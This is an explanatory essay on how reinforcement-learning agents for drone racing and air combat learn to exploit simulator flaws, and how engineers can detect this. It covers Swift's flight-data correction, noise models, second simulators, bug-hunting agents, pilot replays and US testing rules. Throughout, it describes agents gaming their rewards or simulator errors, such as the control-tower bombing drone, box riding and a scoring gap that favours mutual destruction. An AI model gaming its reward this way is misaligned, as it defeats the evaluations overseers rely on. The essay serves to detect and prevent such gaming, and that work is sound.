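Emelia Probasco responded to the story of the killer drone by saying that such behaviour is the reason to test in simulation. Testing in simulation would catch a drone that bombs its own control tower, because anyone who watches the replay will notice. An exploit is harder to catch, because the simulator in which the agent learned it also scores it as a success. Engineers need to check the agent's behaviour against something outside the simulator, such as recordings of real flights, a second simulator, the laws of physics or a pilot's judgement.

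The best-measured example is civilian. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small drone that learned to race in a simulator and then beat human champions on a real track.

### How Swift's engineers measured their simulator's errors

In drone racing, pilots steer four-propeller drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Swift raced on a track with seven square gates and a 75-metre lap, in a space 30 metres long, 30 wide and 8 high. The first drone to finish three laps won. Swift's drone had the same weight, shape and propulsion as its rivals' but flew itself, using one camera, a motion sensor and a small computer.

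Its perception software estimated the drone's position, speed and orientation. A policy then turned that estimate, the next gate's position and the previous command into a total thrust and three rates of rotation. The engineers trained the policy with RL for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation. They rewarded progress towards the next gate, smooth commands and keeping the gate in the camera's view, and they penalized crashes.

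The camera term addressed an unrealistic assumption about the drone's sensors. A simulated drone that always receives its exact position gains nothing by pointing its camera where it is going, but a real drone estimates its position less accurately when it can't see a gate.

The simulator was already good. It included the battery's falling voltage and the peculiarities of the commercial flight controller, and it predicted the commands to each motor with an error of less than 1 percent. Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless found that a policy trained purely in simulation flies poorly on real hardware unless someone deals with the differences that remain. They did so in five steps:

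1. They trained a first policy in the simulator, giving it the drone's exact state.
2. They flew this policy on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in total. An external motion-capture system supplied the drone's true position, so the policy did not yet depend on the onboard estimates.
3. They subtracted the true state from the onboard estimate at each moment, which gave the perception error.
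4. They worked out how far the drone's real acceleration differed from the simulator's prediction, which gave the dynamics error.
5. They added models of both errors to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

In the improved simulator,

observation = true state + ε(state)

acceleration = simulator's equations + a(state, thrust)

The perception error ε varied randomly from one run to the next, so the engineers modelled it with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits a family of smooth curves to the data, and drew a new curve for each simulated flight. The dynamics error a was largely repeatable. For any simulated moment, the program used the average error of the five most similar moments among the 800 to 1,000 it had recorded.

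Because the trained policy itself flew the test, this procedure covers the unusual states in which the policy spends its time, which checks against flights by human pilots do not. If the policy had learned to gain speed because the simulator lacked a force, the recordings would have included the manoeuvres in which that force mattered. Averaging the five recorded errors also limits the damage from a bad correction, since the average cannot exceed the largest error.

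### What the correction was worth

Each of the three human champions practised on the track for a week before racing Swift.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP world cup | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 41 to 77 percent, so the races alone do not establish that it was the better racer. Its best time, half a second faster than the best human time, is stronger evidence. Swift lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It hit opponents because the policy received no information about the other drone.

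Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three other controllers in four simulated worlds to find out what the recorded data contributed. The first was a policy trained in the simplest world and used unchanged in the others, the second was a policy trained with domain randomisation, and the third was a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path.

| Flight physics | What the controller receives | Three rivals | Swift |
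|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Exact state | All complete the track | Completes the track |
| Simple | State with realistic errors | None completes a lap | Completes it slightly more slowly |
| Detailed | Exact state | None completes a lap | Completes it slightly more slowly |
| Detailed | State with realistic errors | None completes a lap | Completes it slightly more slowly |

The conventional controller had the fastest lap in the simple world but could not finish a lap in any of the others, so a ranking based on the simple world alone would have wrongly put it first.

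The comparison favours Swift in one respect. Its engineers built the realistic errors from the same recordings they had used to retrain it, so only Swift had been trained to handle them. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and gave all three rivals the error model in the second world. The rivals then got further round the track, but only Swift completed it reliably. The flights are evidence that the finished system works, but the evidence for the retraining step comes from simulation, because no rival raced the champions on the real track.

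Swift was also tuned to a single track. Its perception software relied on the surroundings looking as they had during training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail if the lighting changes. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi where the organisers had designed both the track and the drones. It flew with one forward-facing camera and a neural network trained with RL.

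Combat drones have also used their own cameras to fly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that in a June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, Ukrainian quadcopters could adjust their path after losing the radio signal and identify targets by computer vision, though operators chose the final targets. Such raids are evidence that onboard vision works in combat, but they don't compare one policy before and after a correction, as was done with Swift.

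### Applying the method to a fighter

Engineers could use Swift's method on a fighter, and they already have some of the equipment. When the X-62A used an infrared pod to intercept a T-38 jet trainer in 2026, the T-38's own navigation system could have supplied its true position. Engineers could subtract that position from the pod's estimate to get the perception error at every distance and angle flown, then add the error to the simulator before retraining the policy.

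Swift needed only 50 seconds of data because it flew the same lap repeatedly, but an air combat agent meets a different situation in every fight and may visit states that no recording covers. The method also needs a true value to subtract, which for missiles would have to come from target drones or classified test records.

Corrections based on measurements do not address gaps in a simulator's rules. For example, comparing accelerations will not reveal that a simulator ignores collisions or counts a head-on hit the same as one from behind. The table shows which kinds of exploit each method can address.

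| Method | Physics artifacts | Sensor idealisations | Rule gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the simulator from flight data | Yes, near the recorded states | Yes, if the true positions are known | No |
| Adding noise and delay | No | Yes, if the noise resembles the real sensor's | No |
| Domain randomisation | Wrong values, but not missing forces | Partly | No |
| Testing in a second simulator | Errors that the two do not share | Yes, if the second models the sensors | Only if its rules differ |
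| Agents trained to find bugs | Gains that break a known law | Rarely | Only if someone has written down what should be impossible |
| Replays watched by pilots | Large ones | Sometimes | Yes, this is its main strength |

The table omits runtime safety filters like the one tested on the X-62A because they limit what a policy can do in flight but do not reveal the cause of its behavior.

### Adding noise and delay

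The simplest way to stop an agent from exploiting perfect information is to have the simulator add random error to the enemy's position during training, and perhaps report that position late. The agent then gains nothing from learning a tactic that needs an exact position.

The kind of noise matters as much as the amount. Many simulators draw a fresh error at every step, and an agent can remove most of that by averaging. If each reading has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two readings have a correlation of ρ, the average of n readings has a typical error of

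σ · √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, at the closing speed used earlier for a head-on pass, an agent whose estimate of its opponent's position was always 30 feet off to one side would have done 0.18 of damage instead of 0.69. If a designer instead added a new random 30-foot error to each reading, and the agent received 50 readings a second, it could cut the error to 6 feet by averaging half a second of readings and allowing for the opponent's known speed. A 6-foot error is too small to reduce its damage at any range down to the gun's minimum, so the perfect-information tactic would still work almost as well.

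A real radar or camera often errs in the same direction for seconds at a time. If the errors in any two readings have a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, averaging the same 25 readings reduces the error only from 30 feet to 28.5, and the pass does about 0.21 of damage. Adding fresh noise at every step can therefore appear to fix the old artifact while creating a new one, an error that averaging removes. Swift's engineers avoided this by sampling smooth error curves that drifted during a flight, as the real errors did.

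During a delay of a tenth of a second, an enemy crossing the agent's nose at 500 feet per second moves 50 feet. Inside about 2,900 feet, that takes it from the centre of the Trials' gun cone to outside it, unless the agent has learned to aim ahead. Swift's delay from sensing to command was about 40 milliseconds, in which a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 1.1 metres. The human champions needed about 220 milliseconds on average, so Swift had a real advantage in reaction time.

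### Why domain randomisation cannot supply a missing force

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's parameters during training. It works best on quantities that the simulator includes but whose values are uncertain, such as weight, engine response or drag.

Randomizing the simulator's parameters can't remove an exploit that relies on a force the simulator leaves out. In the earlier example of an aircraft that slides sideways, suppose that the missing drag is 10 percent at an angle of five degrees. A designer unaware of this multiplies all drag by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 in each training fight. Flying sideways still adds no drag in any of those fights, so the incentive to do it is unchanged. Random pushes on the aircraft don't help either, because they average out to zero whichever way it points and so add no penalty for flying sideways.

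In this example, randomisation probably makes the policy safe to fly, because the real aircraft's extra 10 percent of drag lies within the range that the policy met in training. But the aircraft will still lose speed in every turn and lose fights that the policy won in simulation. The policy would pass a flight test that checks only for crashes.

Randomising over a wide range can also make a policy more cautious than the real aircraft requires. By the formula given earlier for the X-62A, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second turns with a radius of 712 metres at 9g and 920 metres at 7g. If a designer is unsure which limit applies and randomises between them, a policy that cannot tell which aircraft it is flying has to leave room for the wider turn every time. Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomise the drone's dynamics and relied on the recorded flights instead. In their comparison,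 the policy trained with randomisation did not complete a lap in any of the three more realistic worlds, although a different range of settings might have done better.

### A simulator the policy has never seen

If a policy wins because of an error in one simulator, it should do worse in another that lacks the error. This test needs no aircraft and no retraining. Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison across four simulated environments amounts to such a test, and it revealed weaknesses in all three rival methods before anyone risked a drone.

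Testing a policy in a second simulator adds nothing if both simulators make the same mistake, a weakness shared by the majority voting between programs that Robert Feldt studied in the 1990s. Many air combat simulators share parts. The Trials, BVR Gym and several university projects all calculate flight with JSBSim, so moving a policy between them changes the weapons and rules but not the flight equations. Exposing a physics artifact requires a second simulator with different flight software, while exposing a rule gap requires one with different rules, such as limited gun ammunition or collisions that destroy both aircraft.

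A policy may do poorly in the second simulator because it is brittle, even if it did not exploit the first one. Sun and Tan's F-16 policy, which won fewer than half of its fights in other aircraft, may have been brittle. Briefly retraining a policy in the second simulator helps to tell brittleness from exploitation, as retraining in a corrected simulator does.

Research projects often test policies only in the simulator they were trained in. In *ACE*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano that shares its name with DARPA's programme, Greco trained two dogfighting agents against each other in JSBSim, giving each full information about its opponent. Over ten evaluation fights in the same set-up, one agent landed 15.0 shots on average and the other 1.7. *ACE* plausibly attributes the imbalance to self-play settling on one dominant policy, but the dominant agent might also have found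 a flaw in the simulator that the other had not. Running more fights in the same simulator would not show which explanation is right.

Greco first developed rewards and training methods in a simpler simulator, then trained again in JSBSim. Behaviour that had been reliable in the simple simulator became less stable under realistic flight dynamics. In one JSBSim task, which only required reaching a fixed point in the air, the best agents succeeded in 44 of 100 attempts.

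### Agents that hunt for bugs

An agent rewarded for winning finds only the flaws that help it win. Engineers can also reward an agent for finding flaws, then fix the ones it finds. DARPA's Gamebreaker project applied a similar idea to video game balance. Researchers working with the Chinese games company NetEase reported in 2019 that an automated tester called Wuji had found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the games' developers confirmed. Wuji's agents earned rewards for making progress in the game and for reaching new situations.

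In a flight simulator, the reward could come from a law of physics. An aircraft's energy, expressed as a height, is

E = h + v² / 2g

where h is its altitude and v its speed. Only the engine can add to this in still air, and it can add no more than v·T/W metres per second, where T is the thrust and W the weight. An aircraft whose thrust equals its weight, flying at 250 metres per second, can gain at most 250 metres of energy height each second. The bug-hunting agent would earn a point for every metre above that limit. Any score above zero would mean that the simulator had created energy, and the recorded flight would show how.

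This reward would have caught Karl Sims's twitching swimmers if its limit were adapted to their simulated muscles. A related check would probably have caught the overflow in Feldt's brake simulator, because an aircraft cannot slow down while the force on it is zero. Neither check would find the missing drag in sideways flight, because an aircraft that loses slightly too little speed still gains less energy than its engine could supply.

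With a second simulator, engineers can use a more sensitive reward. They can give both simulators the same controls from the same starting point and reward the agent for the difference between the results after a few seconds. The agent then searches for the manoeuvres on which the simulators disagree most, and a test pilot can fly those few to find out which simulator is right. This would use flight time much better than flying typical manoeuvres, on which the simulators probably agree. The method would not reveal errors that both simulators share.

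Rule gaps are harder to find automatically, because someone must first specify what should not happen. Reading the scoring rules can reveal a gap faster than training an agent. One of the two reward schemes in Greco's thesis gives both aircraft zero if they destroy each other in the same step, but gives an aircraft destroyed alone a large penalty. A losing agent could therefore avoid the penalty by trading its aircraft for the enemy's. A commander might accept that trade for a cheap drone but not for a crewed fighter. Greco's reported dogfight results came from the other scheme, which penalises an agent for being destroyed.

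### What pilots can see in a replay

Pilots are the best judges of whether a tactic would make sense against a real enemy. Pilots who reviewed Shield AI's agent noticed its rushed gun approaches, but only after it had flown. Replay software lets pilots review tactics before flight. Greco recorded every trajectory for inspection in TacView, a program that displays flights in three dimensions.

How many replays pilots must watch depends on how often the exploit appears. If it occurs in a fraction p of fights, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is

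1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Pilots who watch ten replays have a 40 percent chance of seeing an exploit that appears in one fight in twenty. For a 95 percent chance, they need to watch 59 replays, or 299 if the exploit appears in one fight in a hundred. They could reduce the number by watching fights that the agent won unusually quickly or from a losing position, since an exploit is more likely there than in an ordinary win.

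Even then, pilots would miss a small gain, such as 2 percent too much speed in a turn. A more systematic review could follow Kaufmann and colleagues' analysis of Swift, which divided the track into segments and measured where Swift gained time over each human pilot. Swift took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average and flew tighter turns, most clearly in a descending half-loop through two gates. Humans were faster at the start and end of that manoeuvre but slower overall. They also turned to face the next gate earlier, while Swift had apparently learned to rely on its motion sensor and other features of the surroundings for part of the turn.

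Reviewers could divide each simulated dogfight into phases, find the phase in which the agent gains its advantage, and ask what that advantage depends on. An advantage that appears only when the enemy is behind the agent, where forward radar could not detect it, suggests that the simulator idealises the agent's sensors.

### Why a corrected simulator can be exploited again

Developers usually remove an exploit by correcting the simulator and training again, but the new training run searches the corrected simulator just as thoroughly and may find other exploits. For example, Baker and colleagues penalized agents for leaving the play area, but this did not stop agents from using another exploit, riding boxes.

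Suppose an agent that exploits no simulator flaws would win 50 fights in 100. The simulator has three flaws. Each allows a different tactic, and these tactics add 12, 9 and 4 wins, but the agent can use only one at a time. It learns the first and wins 62. After engineers correct that flaw and retrain the agent, it switches to the second tactic and wins 59. Nine of those wins still come from a flaw, and the drop of three understates the 12 wins that the first flaw added. Engineers who looked only at the win rate could miss this, so after any correction they also have to look at how the agent wins.

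Correcting a simulator can also introduce new errors. A model fitted to recorded flights is most accurate in the states those flights covered, and a retrained policy may move away from those states, particularly if doing so increases its reward. Recordings of the old policy then contain little information about how the new one behaves.

Swift's engineers checked for this by repeating the cycle. They flew the retrained policy on the real track, this time using only its onboard sensors, measured the errors again and trained a third version. In simulation, the second and third versions differed by 0.02 seconds in lap time and by 9 centimetres in distance from the gate centres. The lap-time difference was small compared with the 0.16 seconds by which Swift's best lap beat the humans' best, so one round of correction had been enough.

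That result depended on the task. A fixed track keeps the policy in much the same states however often it is retrained, and Swift ignored its opponent. In self-play, each new policy faces a new opponent, which can push the fight into states that neither has visited before. It still makes sense to repeat the cycle for an air combat agent until nothing changes, but that might take many rounds of flying.

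### What US rules require of simulation evidence

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once a person activates them. Its testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A learned agent that flies a fighter while the pilot approves each target would normally count as semi-autonomous.

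The directive requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic testing, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. These requirements are broad enough to cover all three kinds of exploit. For example, an agent that needs to know exactly where its enemy is should fail a test against an enemy that jams its radar.

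Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must confirm that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate requirement to test. An enacted provision summarised in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

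The directive's testing rules mention simulation only once. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, developers must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as modelling and simulation "whenever feasible". This is sensible for conventional software. For a learned policy, however, the change may be a retrained network, and the most convenient simulator is the one that trained it. If developers use that simulator for the check, a new exploit would pass because the test would contain the same flaw that produced it. The directive does not address training and testing a policy in the same simulator. It does require extra testing if a change produces a new operating state, but a policy can adopt a new tactic without producing one.

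A separate Pentagon instruction on models and simulations in general, number 5000.61, defines validation as judging how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. Approving a simulator for training pilots therefore does not approve it for training a policy, because training pushes a policy toward simulator errors that a pilot would never meet. An official applying this definition strictly could require separate evidence for each use. The directive leaves detailed guidance on testing AI in weapons to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, so that office would be a natural one to specify which simulators count as independent.

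The directive is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September 2026. Just Security described the update as still pending during the 90-day period.

Both commentaries concentrate on definitions. The Just Security commentary recommends that the Pentagon clarify how precisely an operator must identify a group of targets, and the CSIS commentary recommends that the rules treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Neither change would affect how developers test a learned policy. A short addition to the testing rules could require simulation evidence for such a policy to come from a simulator that was not used to train it and that has separately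 written flight, sensor and weapon models.
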